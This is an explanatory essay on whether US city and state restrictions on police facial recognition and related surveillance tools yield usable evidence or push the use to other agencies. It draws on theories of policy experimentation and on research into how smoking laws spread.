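# Do Local AI Restrictions Produce Usable Evidence or Displace Deployment?

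## What local AI restrictions are and what is claimed for them

Local AI restrictions are US city, county or state rules that ban, pause or set conditions on a use of artificial intelligence. Most of the well-known ones concern police work, especially facial recognition, which San Francisco barred its own departments from using in May 2019. Supporters hope the rest of the country can learn from such laws, while critics argue that the banned use continues elsewhere.

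A detective in a city that has just banned police use of facial recognition may have a still from a shop camera that shows a robber's face. If she works the case without a face search, lawmakers elsewhere can use her city to see how policing goes without the tool, including how many robberies stay unsolved and how many innocent people stay out of jail. If she instead emails the still to the next town, where an analyst runs the search and sends back a name, the ban has changed little except who runs the search. Comparing the two towns then can't show the effect of going without facial recognition, because both use it, even though one does not appear in the records as a user.

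### How a facial recognition search works

A facial recognition search starts with a picture of someone the police cannot name. NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the New York police department's use policy, sets out the steps. An investigator submits the picture, known as the probe image, with a case number. A trained examiner checks that the purpose is allowed and runs the image against a stored collection, which in New York holds only arrest and parole photographs. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores how alike the sets are, according to the *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) from the Security Industry Association, the trade group for security vendors. The search returns a pool of candidates. The examiner compares them with the probe image by eye (ears, hairline, scars, tattoos), colleagues check the result, and a supervisor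 approves or rejects it. Under the NYPD policy, an approved candidate is only a lead, and the investigator needs other evidence before making an arrest.

The search does not have to be run where the crime happened, because it requires only an image file and a database. The NYPD will run one for an outside police agency that requests it in an active criminal investigation. Many smaller departments have never had their own system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says they turn to state agencies, the FBI or fusion centers, which are joint offices where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. A ban on owning the software does not reduce these departments' access to searches.

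Live facial recognition scans the faces of everyone who walks past a camera and sends an alert when one resembles a face on a watch list. A search, by contrast, is run after an event to identify one unknown person. Live recognition also needs cameras on the spot, so a detective cannot obtain it by emailing a photograph. The NYPD policy prohibits it on the department's own cameras. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, knew of no documented use by US police as of January 2025, but reports of police use in New Orleans emerged within months.

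### The forms of restriction

San Francisco's facial recognition law is the standard example of an outright ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny*, a law firm note from the time, describes how the law bars city departments from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using the technology or any information that comes from it. Private companies and federal agencies may still use it. The San Francisco Administrative Code also exempts federally regulated facilities at the city's airport and port.

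A moratorium is a ban with an end date. Baltimore enacted one on facial recognition in August 2021, and it expired on December 31, 2022, according to the law firm Hunton. Unusually, it covered private firms and individuals, with up to twelve months in prison for a violation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Baltimore City's Ban on Facial Recognition Now in Effect* (2021). The Baltimore police could still run face searches on the state's image database. The department was technically a state agency outside the city's control, as the Maryland Association of Counties' *Baltimore Moves to (Mostly) Ban Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) noted.

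Surveillance oversight ordinances, often called CCOPS (Community Control Over Police Surveillance) laws, regulate how local agencies adopt and use surveillance tools without banning any in advance. According to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), an agency that wants a new tool usually has to write an impact report and a use policy, win a vote of the elected council, and then report every year on how it used the tool. Seattle has such an ordinance, and its council attached a condition to a pilot of police street cameras that requires the council itself to evaluate the results in 2026 and 2027, according to the Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025). Few local rules come closer to a planned experiment. These ordinances bind only the agencies of the city or county that passed them.

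Some local restrictions are imposed without legislation. On February 6, 2026, Milwaukee police chief Jeffrey Norman banned facial recognition throughout his department. The day before, commissioners had learned at a five-hour public meeting that officers were still getting searches done elsewhere. Morales and Gutierrez (2026) attribute the decision to public pressure in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*. The order covers only the police department, but the county sheriff separately dropped a potential deal with a facial recognition vendor. The police department still called the technology useful, and its ban was to last only until the city settled on a formal policy.

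State statutes have the widest reach. Montana's 2023 facial recognition law requires a warrant, limits searches to serious crimes and gives defendants notice, with exceptions for emergencies and for identifying missing or dead people. A statewide rule can prevent the use of a neighboring town to get around a restriction, at least within the state. But Virginia's 2021 law covered local and campus police and not the state police, according to Smyth's (2021) Associated Press report, *States push back against use of facial recognition by police*.

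A city has no authority over other cities or federal agencies, but leaving private firms out of its restrictions is mostly a choice. Baltimore and Portland, Oregon, wrote laws that cover shops, but most cities did not try.

### Adoption since 2016

The oversight ordinances came first. California affiliates of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began with a model text in 2014, and Santa Clara County passed the first ordinance in 2016, by EFF's account. San Francisco included its ban in such an ordinance on May 14, 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that the sponsor, Aaron Peskin, expected to amend the ordinance as the policy developed. The city amended it later that year.

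By January 2021 at least 25 local governments had some limit on police technology. DeGroff and Cahn (2021), in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, counted 13 facial recognition bans and 15 oversight rules, with some places on both lists. One of the 13 bans was statewide, in Massachusetts, where the governor had the bill cut back, leaving police able to request searches through the registry of motor vehicles. The other 12 were in cities and towns. *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, counted roughly 18 city bans at nearly the same date. Such tallies depend on what the counter calls a ban.

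Biometric Update found that five more municipalities followed in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023, while New Orleans repealed its ban. Anchorage, Alaska, is a partial exception. *Anchorage Assembly heavily limits city use of facial recognition technology* (Early, 2023) reported that the Assembly voted 10 to 1 in April 2023 to require a public hearing and Assembly approval before the city could use facial recognition. Police could still work with outside agencies that use it to identify human remains, missing persons and victims of trafficking or child abuse. States kept adding restrictions over the same period, and the number with limits on police use rose from 12 to 15, by Laperruque's count.

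In the latest tally, from December 2025, the Security Industry Association found laws specifically on facial recognition in 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions. The drop from Laperruque's count of 15 states probably reflects different definitions more than repeals, since that count includes New Jersey, where the limit comes from a court ruling. Oversight ordinances are in force in 26 jurisdictions, according to an undated ACLU of Wisconsin page. The two lists overlap, so adding them would count some jurisdictions twice.

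Local lawmakers became active again in 2026, and much of the new activity concerns license plate readers, camera systems that automatically read plates and store where and when each vehicle passed. Alaska's Matanuska-Susitna Borough banned its own use of them in September (Mat-Su Sentinel, *Mat-Su Assembly bans borough use of Flock-style license plate readers*, 2026). In November, the city council of New Bedford, Massachusetts, overrode the mayor's veto to ban readers from the vendor Flock Safety (The Providence Focal, *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras*, 2026).

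Anchorage chose oversight over a ban. On November 4, its Assembly voted 11 to 1 for an ordinance that requires written police policies, a vote on contracts that materially expand surveillance, and a yearly public report. An amendment to require a warrant, probable cause or an emergency before a plate reader search failed 5 to 7 (Green, 2026, *Anchorage passes surveillance rules, rejects new limits on plate reader searches*).

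### The two claims

People who expect local laws to teach something mean different things by that. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* presented the city's law as a standard and encouraged other communities to follow, which they could do without data on its effects. State lawmakers who favored a pause told the Associated Press in 2021 that they wanted time to evaluate how and why police use the technology. Laperruque hopes that state laws will show others how limits can protect people while still allowing for public safety, and results could support or contradict that claim.

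Many supporters would pass these laws even if nobody learned anything from them. EFF, for example, calls the bans necessary to protect residents from harm, and a law can do that without producing data.

*Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (Maung, 2026) describes a recent case from New York State that is a strong example of the learning claim. Since 2021, New York City has required businesses to disclose that they collect biometric data, such as face scans. Because of that rule, shoppers learned in early 2026 that some Wegmans supermarkets in the city were using facial recognition. Reporters in Buffalo asked whether local stores did the same, and the company did not answer. Lawrence Dupre, a legislator in surrounding Erie County, drafted a bill modeled on New York City's, then decided that a disclosure rule would in effect permit the practice.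 The county instead banned private collection in most commercial settings. One local law had revealed a fact that another government acted on, but the fact was only that a company used the technology. Nobody had measured how the disclosure rule affected shoppers or theft.

The displacement claim is nearly as old as the bans. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 of them. EFF also worries that if a ban covers the software but not the information it produces, city employees can ask others to run the search. EFF supports bans and wants Congress to stop federal agencies from using the technology as well. In these sources, most of those who raise displacement want wider rules.

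Police groups and industry voices tend to object instead that bans deprive police of a useful tool. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the ban would leave San Francisco "frozen in time with outdated technology". The head of the National Sheriffs' Association called such prohibitions fear-mongering and pointed to murders and trafficking cases that the technology had helped to solve. This objection is in tension with the displacement claim, because if detectives can easily get a search from the next town, a ban cannot prevent them from solving many cases.

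A local restriction can produce useful evidence and displace deployment at the same time. If neighboring jurisdictions ran searches for a city after its ban, a log of those searches would count against the ban, but it would also help a state legislature decide how broad a rule to write.

### What would count as evidence, and as displacement

Usable evidence must measure an outcome, set it against a credible comparison, and come in a form that could change another government's decision. Many published figures measure an outcome but lack a credible comparison. For example, Biometric Update reported that after New Orleans lifted its ban on facial recognition, police used it 13 times between October 2022 and July 2023. They got possible identities in five cases, two of them bad matches, and made no arrests. Opponents can read this as proof that the tool is useless, while supporters can reply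 that 13 searches are too few to tell. Neither side is likely to persuade the other without knowing how similar cases went when nobody ran a search.

San Francisco's police had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported, so a comparison of the department's own use before and after 2019 would mostly compare two periods of disuse. Anchorage's police also said they were not using facial recognition when the Assembly restricted it. If so, there is little effect on police use to measure there either.

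The first draft of Anchorage's 2026 ordinance addressed the condition about form. Under the Anchorage Assembly's *AO No. 2026-108* (2026), an agency that wanted a new tool would have had to submit the available evidence on effectiveness, including published outcome data from comparable jurisdictions. It would also have had to report whether any of those jurisdictions had dropped the same technology or vendor in the past three years, and why. Members worked from the mayor's version instead. By each June 1, the city must now publish counts of plate reader hits, arrests tied to them and investigations that used them. Another city could easily read those counts, but it would have to find its own comparison.

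Displacement means that a restricted use continues through an agency, company or place that the restriction does not reach. The term implies that the use moved there, which is harder to show than the use itself. If the FBI ran facial recognition searches in a city before the ban and continues at the same rate afterwards, those searches have not been displaced. Displacement can occur by four routes, which should be considered separately.

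The most direct way around a ban on police face recognition is through a neighboring agency. Milwaukee's police used this route before their chief's order, and San Francisco's obtained a match after sending a bulletin to other departments. Whether a ban closes this route depends largely on its wording. Boston forbids its police to ask another agency for a search, but a result that arrives unasked is harder to keep out. DeGroff and Cahn marked 7 of their 13 bans as having an exception for information from third parties, while EFF, looking at 17 bans about a year later, found that 12 had no exemption for using outside results in a specific investigation. The two probably differ over how to class unsolicited tips. Berkeley, California, requires its employees to log any result they receive by accident and include it in a yearly report, so a suspicious pattern would at least be visible.

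A second route is through a private body, such as a store or a camera network, that scans faces itself and may pass a name to the police. Bans on use by city departments do not cover private scanning, and the same clauses about outside information determine whether officers may use the result.

A federal agency may also take over the use. Local lawmakers can bar their own officers from requesting an FBI search, but they cannot stop the FBI from running one.

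Finally, police may switch to a different technology that serves the same purpose. Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out to vendors in 2019 that the bans then under discussion did not cover related surveillance tools. Some cities have tried to cover them. Oakland's definition of face recognition includes software that infers emotion or associations from a person's head or body, and the Anchorage draft would have required a vote before police could turn on features that search video by a person's appearance or follow someone from camera to camera. Substitution is the hardest of the four to prove, because a department may buy plate readers whether or not its city restricts facial recognition, and a plate reader identifies a car but not who was driving.

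## What theory predicts about learning and displacement

The best-known image of governments learning from one another's laws comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). A 1925 Oklahoma law barred anyone from making or selling ice without a state license, and the licensing commission could reject an applicant if existing plants already met local needs. A licensed company sued to stop Liebmann, an unlicensed competitor. The majority struck down the restriction, holding that calling a law an experiment does not save it if it infringes constitutional liberty. Brandeis would have upheld the law. He wrote that one "courageous State" could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

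Brandeis argued that judges should be slow to forbid trials in economic policy, because science and invention had advanced through trial and error. He did not claim that Oklahoma's policy was a good one. Some business leaders in the Depression believed that industries with too much capacity needed limits on new entrants, and he wrote that nobody knew whether they were right. His argument supports permitting experiments, but it leaves open whether states will choose to run them, whether anyone will measure the results, and whether other governments will pay attention.

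A law's effects often cross the border, though the phrase about risk also assumes that they don't. Gerken and Dawson's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* cites a Vermont rule that required labels on genetically modified food sold in the state, even when the producer had no facilities there. A city's facial recognition ban can also have effects next door if the neighboring department's analysts take on the city's searches.

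### Why local politicians may prefer to wait

Brandeis's argument relied on a courageous state, and *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman 1980) began the formal study of what politicians gain from such courage. Suppose a mayor is considering a policy that no city has tried. If it fails, voters may blame her at the next election. If it works, her city benefits, but so does every city that copies it without having taken the risk. A mayor who wants to keep her job may therefore wait for another city to go first. When every mayor reasons this way, cities run too few experiments.

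The argument holds only if politicians care about reelection, outsiders can see the results, and policies are easy to copy. Some evidence supports the part about elections. *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation* examined the period around the 1996 US welfare reform, when states could try many untested rules. Governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking another term. Governors with strong electoral support experimented less than those with little, perhaps because they had more to lose. Both patterns remained when the analysis accounted for ideology and learning between states.

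The argument fits AI restrictions less clearly. Supporters who mainly want protection from facial recognition are glad when other cities copy their law. A ban also carries little political risk where police were not using the tool or can have the next town run a search for them. Local governments could therefore pass many bans without often testing what happens when police lose a tool they rely on.

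Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, found another limit to the pessimistic view. Adding local governments makes free-riding worse when there is only one new policy to test. When there are several, each local policymaker learns more by trying something different than by repeating a neighbor's trial, and free-riding can then encourage variety. Cities that want to restrict facial recognition have several policies to choose from, including bans, moratoria and rules that require a council vote.

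### Whether neighbors can use the results

Variety has a drawback if each government tries something that suits only itself. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) asks which policies governments choose to test when they know others are watching. Callander and Harstad's 2013 working paper sets out the model, in which two districts want somewhat different policies. Each district picks a policy and then decides whether to experiment with it at a cost, k. An experiment succeeds with probability p, and success adds 1 to the policy's value. After seeing both results, each district adopts whichever of the two policies suits it better, but loses some value if that policy is far from the one it wanted.

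In the paper's numerical example, an experiment succeeds with probability p = 1/3 and costs k = 1/4. A district on its own will experiment, because the expected gain of 1/3 exceeds the cost. If a neighbor with identical tastes is already experimenting with the same policy, the district gains from its own experiment only when that experiment succeeds and the neighbor's fails, which happens with probability 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. That is less than 1/4, so the district waits and copies its neighbor. But the second experiment would have been worth 2/9 to each district, or 4/9 to the two together, well above its cost.

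If the neighbor's policy is a poor fit, copying is less attractive. The condition for a district to experiment when its neighbor does so too is

p(1 − p) + p² × (loss from using the neighbor's policy − loss from using its own) ≥ k.

The first term is the chance that only the district's own experiment succeeds. The second covers the cases in which both experiments succeed and the district keeps its preferred policy. A district that wants its neighbor to do some of the experimenting can raise the neighbor's second term by choosing a policy the neighbor would dislike.

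Both districts do this in equilibrium, even though it means testing policies more extreme than they want. Suppose that their preferred policies are 0.4 apart, and that a district's loss from a policy equals the square of its distance from the one it prefers. With the same p and k, the most useful pair of experiments in the model is about 0.22 apart, close enough for each district to adopt the other's policy. The districts instead choose policies about 0.63 apart. Callander and Harstad conclude that an experiment may bring the rest of the country neither risk nor benefit.

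A central government can reduce the problem by imposing one policy on every district after they experiment. A district that doesn't experiment then risks having to adopt its neighbor's failed policy, so it has a reason to compete to have its own policy chosen. Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament. With two districts, a tournament can do better than leaving them alone only if an experiment is more likely to fail than to succeed. With more districts, the advantage disappears once their number reaches 1/p, which is three in the example. The tournament also depends on a central law eventually passing, and local laws can make a state law either more likely (the snowball effect) or less likely (the pressure valve effect).

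The weakest assumption for AI restrictions seems to be that everyone can see whether an experiment succeeded. After a facial recognition ban, supporters may count fewer wrongful arrests as success while opponents point to unsolved robberies, and nobody may have reliable figures for either. The prediction that governments will choose policies their neighbors dislike doesn't fit well either, because surveillance oversight ordinances began with a model text from ACLU affiliates that was meant for other places to copy.

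### Who designs the experiments

Callander and Harstad share Brandeis's assumption that most new policies start in the states and that the best ones move up to the national level, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015). Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, think this misdescribes who does the work of making state policy. State officials are short of money and expertise and have the usual reasons to let other states go first, yet states regularly pass new kinds of laws. Tyler and Gerken attribute these laws to networks of interest groups, activists and funders, which do most of what it takes to enact a policy, give elected officials reasons to support it, and use federal power to change the conditions under which states act.

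In Iowa, for instance, Republicans took full control of the state government after the 2016 elections and passed a new law on public-sector unions. The bill drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that works with state legislators, and another national organization ran mailers and advertisements for it. In technology law, the campaign group Issue One (2026) reports that an Amazon lobbyist drafted the Virginia privacy bill that became the industry's preferred template. Groups pushing for AI regulation also try to influence state law. Two of them spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March of one year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*.

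Outside groups that design local laws solve part of Rose-Ackerman's problem. A national group is willing to pay for the first law if it hopes to see fifty copies, and near-identical texts make places easier to compare. But such a group will tend to pick places where it can win, which may be poor places for a test, and it has little reason to drop the policy after a bad result. Tyler and Gerken's account also explains where bills come from better than it explains what local officials do with them. In Erie County, for example, a legislator started from New York City's disclosure rule and ended up with a ban. Anchorage's Assembly set aside a draft that called for agencies to provide outcome data from comparable places.

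A law can be a good or a bad experiment no matter who writes it. In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen place policy experiments on a continuum of rigor that depends partly on how well they control for confounding variables (other influences on the outcome). Most local AI bans would sit near the bottom, because councils that want a ban pass one when they choose, often while changing other police policies.

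### Why the places that ban are not a random sample

A researcher can deal with some of this by comparing a city that bans facial recognition with a similar one that doesn't, usually with difference-in-differences, which compares how much each city changed over the same period. The method works if the two cities would have followed the same trend without the ban, and estimates of crime after bans in Massachusetts rely on that assumption. Even if an estimate is correct for the cities that chose a ban, it may be wrong for other cities.

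Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, shows how large this second error can be. Opower worked with electric utilities to mail households a letter comparing their energy use with their neighbors'. The utilities chose at random which households received it, so each trial gave a reliable estimate for its own site. Allcott had results from 111 trials covering 8.6 million households. In the first ten sites, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7 percent. He used detailed household data from those ten to predict the average effect in the next 101, adjusting for differences such as electric heating. The true average was 1.26 percent, and his predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, or roughly a third to a half.

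The early sites were unusual in ways that also made the letters work better. Utilities in environmentalist areas were more eager to adopt the program, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities began with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut. For-profit utilities tended to join later and got smaller effects. Allcott calls the resulting error site selection bias. A study avoids it only if, after adjusting for measured differences, the average effect in the places studied equals the average effect in the places a policymaker cares about. Running more trials doesn't remove the bias if the same kinds of utilities keep volunteering.

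Researchers have found it difficult to choose sites at random. Allcott describes an evaluation of US job training programs whose organizers had hoped to do so, but only 16 of the 200 sites they approached agreed to take part.

For facial recognition, the bias could run in either direction. A city whose police rarely used the technology loses little by banning it, so its experience would understate what a heavy user stands to lose. A city that acts after a string of bad matches might prevent more wrongful arrests with a ban than a city with careful examiners would. Knowing how many searches each city ran beforehand, and how well it ran them, would help with both problems, though it would not capture everything that makes a council favor a ban. A state could do better by starting a restriction in randomly chosen counties and extending it later. A statewide law doesn't rule this out, since central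 governments often run different policies in different regions.

### How displacement spoils the measurement

Even a randomly chosen city would give misleading results if its detectives kept getting searches from somewhere else. The diversion share measures how much of the lost activity comes back this way:

diversion share = rise in searches that others run for the city ÷ fall in the city's own searches

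In a hypothetical city, the city's own searches fall from 100 a year to 0 after a ban, while the searches that other agencies run for it rise from 5 to 45. The diversion share is the rise divided by the fall, 40/100, or 0.4. Total searches fall by 60 a year.

Now suppose that losing all 100 searches, with no replacement, would add 10 crimes a year because fewer offenders would get caught. If the effect is proportional to the share of searches lost, a ban that removes 60 percent of them adds 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6 crimes. A study of the city that ignored the borrowed searches would report 6 as the effect of going without facial recognition, when the actual effect is 10.

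Crime can move, just as searches can. Suppose another 2 crimes move to the city from a town of equal size because offenders think they are less likely to get caught in the city. Suppose also that a researcher uses this town as the comparison. The city now has 8 more crimes and the town has 2 fewer. Difference-in-differences subtracts the town's change from the city's, which gives an estimate of 8 − (−2) = 10. The region has only 6 more crimes, since the 2 that moved would have happened anyway.

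The result of 10 happens to equal the effect of losing every search, so a reader who believed that the ban had ended the city's use of facial recognition would see nothing wrong with it. The errors would not cancel with other numbers. If neighbors replaced all 100 searches and no crime moved, the study would find no effect, and critics of facial recognition might take that as proof that the technology never helped.

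The same arithmetic applies to the harms a ban is meant to prevent. If every search is equally likely to lead to a wrongful arrest, a diversion share of 0.4 leaves 40 percent of the risk from the city's former searches in place.

A researcher who knows the diversion share can correct for it. Once the comparison is free of crime that has moved, dividing the measured effect by one minus the share gives the effect of losing all the searches. With a share of 0.4, a measured effect of 6 becomes 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10. The correction becomes unreliable as displacement grows. At a share of 0.9, it multiplies the estimate and any error in it by ten. A clean comparison is also hard to find, because nearby towns are often the most similar to the city and the most likely to exchange crime with it.

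Assuming a proportional effect is probably too simple. Detectives who need another department's help may ask for it only in their most serious or most promising cases. If the 40 borrowed searches are the ones that would have prevented 8 of the 10 crimes, the ban adds only 2 crimes. Delays would increase the ban's effect, since a name that arrives after a week may be less useful than one that arrives the same afternoon.

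The share is easy to get wrong. Without a count from before the ban, someone might divide all 45 outside searches by 100 and get 0.45 instead of 0.4. Outside searches might also have grown without any ban. If they rose by 10 in a similar city that kept its own system, the ban probably accounts for only 30 of the 40 extra searches, and the share falls to 0.3. In a city that had already stopped searching before its ban, as San Francisco had, the fall is zero, so the share is undefined and a researcher can only report how many searches others ran. The share also excludes any switch to a different tool, such as license plate readers.

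Which number matters depends on the decision. A city council considering the same ban, with similar neighbors, would need to know about the 8 extra crimes its residents could expect. A state legislature deciding whether to leave such bans to cities would need the regional increase of 6. If the legislature planned to stop every agency from running searches, it would need the effect of losing all 105 searches that the city used to get from any source, which is 10.5 extra crimes at the same rate. Crime statistics alone are not enough to separate these effects. Researchers also need records from before and after the ban showing who ran each search and for whom.

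## Studies of whether laws and evidence spread between governments

Even complete records from a city with a ban would be of little use if lawmakers elsewhere never looked at them. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the influence of one government's policy choices on another's. They have found plenty of evidence that laws spread this way, but have had more trouble showing that evidence about the laws' results spreads too.

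Much of the best research is on smoking restrictions. Most US states and about half of cities with more than 50,000 people adopted some kind of restriction between 1975 and 2000, at different times. Researchers therefore have far more cases to study than they do for facial recognition.

### From city smoking laws to state laws

Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, asked whether local laws make a state law on the same matter more or less likely. They call it the snowball effect when local laws make a state law more likely. State politicians may see that a local rule is popular and want credit for taking it statewide, and a restaurant owner who has lost smokers to the next town may ask the legislature to put every restaurant under the same rule. Local laws could also make a state law less likely, which they call the pressure valve effect. The people who most wanted a smoking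 law tend to live in the cities that passed one. Once they have it, they may stop lobbying, and legislators can treat the problem as solved. This second effect doesn't occur between states, because a law in Ohio does nothing for people in Michigan who want one.

The study covered three kinds of state law. By 2000, 40 states had restricted smoking in government buildings, 32 had restricted it in restaurants, and 31 had limited the sale of loose cigarettes, which teenagers found easier to buy than full packs. For each kind of law and each year, Shipan and Volden calculated the share of a state's population living in cities that already had a local version.

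The study used event history analysis, which follows each state until it adopts a given kind of law. The data have one row per state per year for each kind of law, marked 1 if the state passed that law that year and 0 if it didn't. Fifty states, 26 years and three kinds of law would make 3,900 rows, but removing the years after adoption, along with the years before 1981 for cigarette-pack laws, leaves 2,256. A logit model then estimates how each factor changes the odds of adoption in a given year, meaning the chance that the state acts divided by the chance that it doesn't. The model also included neighboring states' laws, the strength of health and tobacco lobbies, smoking rates, tobacco farming, ideology, party control and health spending.

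On average, local laws had no detectable effect on whether states adopted their own. The coefficient was -0.68 with a standard error of 0.96, so the true effect could easily have been zero or positive. Laws in neighboring states mattered much more. For a state with four neighbors, each additional neighbor with a law raised the odds of adoption by 59 percent.

A near-zero average could mean that legislatures paid no attention to their cities. It could also mean that the two effects canceled out, with local laws helping in some states and hurting in others. Shipan and Volden expected the difference to depend on legislative professionalism, an index that is high where lawmakers have good salaries, large staffs and long sessions. Such legislatures have the time to study what cities have done, and more of their members are looking for achievements to run on for higher office. Adding an interaction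 between local coverage and professionalism gave

effect of local coverage on the log odds of a state law = -4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism

where coverage runs from 0 (nobody lives under a local law) to 1 (everybody does). Setting the right-hand side to zero gives 4.54 ÷ 14.03, or about 0.32. Below that score, more local coverage makes a state law less likely, and above it more likely. In a state with a score of 0.1, extending local laws to another 10 percent of the population cuts the odds of a state law by about 27 percent. In a state with a score of 0.5, the same extension raises them by about 28 percent.

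The crossing point is uncertain. At 90 percent confidence, the pressure valve effect dominates only below 0.20 and the snowball effect only above 0.52. Just over half of the states fell below 0.20 and about a third fell between the two values, so few states showed a clear snowball effect.

Restaurant laws show how large the effects could be. For these estimates, Shipan and Volden measured professionalism by legislators' salaries in 2000 dollars. Where legislators were unpaid, a state had a 4 percent chance of passing a restaurant law in a given year if no city had one, and a chance close to zero if local laws covered half the population. At a salary of $35,000, the chance was about 2.5 percent with or without local laws. At $70,000, local laws raised it from under 2 percent to more than 16 percent. Over a decade at those yearly rates, a state with well-paid legislators would have less than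 a one in five chance of passing a law without local action, and more than a four in five chance with it.

Strong interest groups seemed to have a similar effect, though the evidence is thinner. In the combined data, local laws made state laws less likely where health organizations had little influence in the state capital and more likely where they had a lot. When Shipan and Volden analyzed each kind of law separately, the pattern was statistically significant only for laws on cigarette packs. For those laws, having another 10 percent of the population under local rules cut the odds of a state law by 56 percent if health groups were not among the state's 20 most influential lobbies, and raised the odds by 16 percent if they were in the top 10.

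McCann, Shipan and Volden (2015), in *Top-Down Federalism*, later found that the same two conditions mattered when influence ran from Congress to the states. Congressional hearings and bills on smoking led to more state laws, even when Congress passed nothing, but only in states with professional legislatures and strong advocates.

These results don't prove that local laws caused or prevented state ones. The 2,256 rows contain only about 100 adoptions, and few of the states had highly professional legislatures. The pressure valve also has a plausible rival explanation. Where the tobacco lobby controlled state politics, health advocates may have turned to city councils because they had no hope of a state law. Local laws would then be common in states that were never going to act, and would seem to be the reason they didn't. The model accounts for the tobacco lobby's strength, but its main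 measures of that strength come from a single point in the 1990s.

The larger gap, for a debate about learning, is that the model does not measure whether the local laws worked. A legislature that copied popular local rules without asking about their effects would produce the same snowball effect as one that studied restaurant receipts and lung disease. Shipan and Volden quote earlier research on New York, where policymakers were reassured that restaurants under local smoking laws had not collapsed. This is a modest example of learning from outcomes, but it is an anecdote and not part of the statistical analysis.

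### Four reasons to copy a neighbor

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate four reasons that one city follows another: learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion. They studied the 675 largest US cities over the same 25 years.

| Mechanism | Why a city acts or holds back | How the study measured it | Result when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
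| Learning | The policy seems to have worked elsewhere | Share of the state's population under local laws | Another 10 percent covered raises the odds of adoption by 49 percent |
| Competition | Customers may leave for places without the rule | Population of cities within 10 miles that lack the law, relative to the city's own | A typical increase (one standard deviation) lowers the odds by 33 percent |
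| Imitation | The city wants to resemble a leading city | Whether the nearest bigger city has the law | Adoption is about three times as likely |
| Coercion | The state has acted or has forbidden local laws | State laws and preemption clauses | A state law lowers the odds by 26 percent, and preemption by 94 percent |

Of the four mechanisms, only learning requires evidence about outcomes. A council that fears losing diners to the next town needs to know whether that town has a smoking law, but it doesn't need a study of the law's health effects. A small city that wants to look as modern as its larger neighbor needs to know only what the neighbor did. When state law forbids or overrides local rules, which is called preemption, even excellent evidence that a local law works may not help a city pass one.

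A preemption law can also prompt localities to act before it takes effect. North Carolina gave its localities three months to pass smoking rules that would survive its preemption law. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before. Three months was too short to learn much about the rules' effects, so a count of new laws would badly overstate how much the localities had learned.

When Shipan and Volden put all four mechanisms into one model, each still mattered, but the estimate for imitation fell by more than half. Much of the apparent copying of the nearest big city was part of a broader response to laws across the state. They then used other cities' laws from two years earlier to test how long each effect lasted. The imitation estimate fell again, by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. One would expect this if cities copy a fashionable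 neighbor quickly or not at all, while evidence stays useful for years.

The effects also varied with city size. For each additional percent of the state's population under local laws, the odds of adoption rose by 3.2 percent in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7 percent in a city of 500,000. If a bigger neighbor had the law, the odds rose by 59 percent in a city of 50,000 but only 34 percent in a city of 500,000, and this effect disappeared at a population of about 1.2 million. Shipan and Volden attribute the stronger learning in big cities to their larger and more professional governments.

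Shipan and Volden's "learning" variable counts how many people live under similar laws, which they call an opportunity to learn. It does not measure learning directly, because they had no record of what any council read or believed. They defend the substitute by noting that cities rarely repealed smoking laws and that public health research had found the laws effective. If a policy clearly works, they reason, a city that has watched many others try it has probably learned that it works. They acknowledge that without such evidence it would be harder to say what cities learn from one another.

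Researchers have not established how facial recognition bans affect crime or wrongful arrests, and New Orleans has repealed its ban. If a future study found that cities were more likely to ban facial recognition after others in their state had done so, it would show that the bans spread, but it would be much weaker evidence that cities learned from each other than the similar finding was for tobacco.

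Public debate between one state's law and the next may offer clues to what lawmakers learned. For a draft paper, *The Diffusion of Policy Perceptions*, Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest (2016) collected about half a million articles published in 38 American newspapers between 1996 and 2014. They used software to find roughly 73,000 paragraphs about smoking restrictions and sort them by topic. Many of the most prominent topics became more or less common depending on which other states had already adopted bans. Laws elsewhere therefore seem to affect how people discuss a policy as well as whether states adopt it. The topics could have shifted because of new evidence or just new talking points, and the method can't show which.

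### Party and the spread of state laws

The tobacco studies end in 2000, and state politics has changed since then. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) traces 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, on subjects including education, guns, taxes and voting. It examines which earlier adopters best predict whether a state will adopt a policy: its geographic neighbors, states with similar populations and economies, states that vote similarly for president, or states controlled by the same party.

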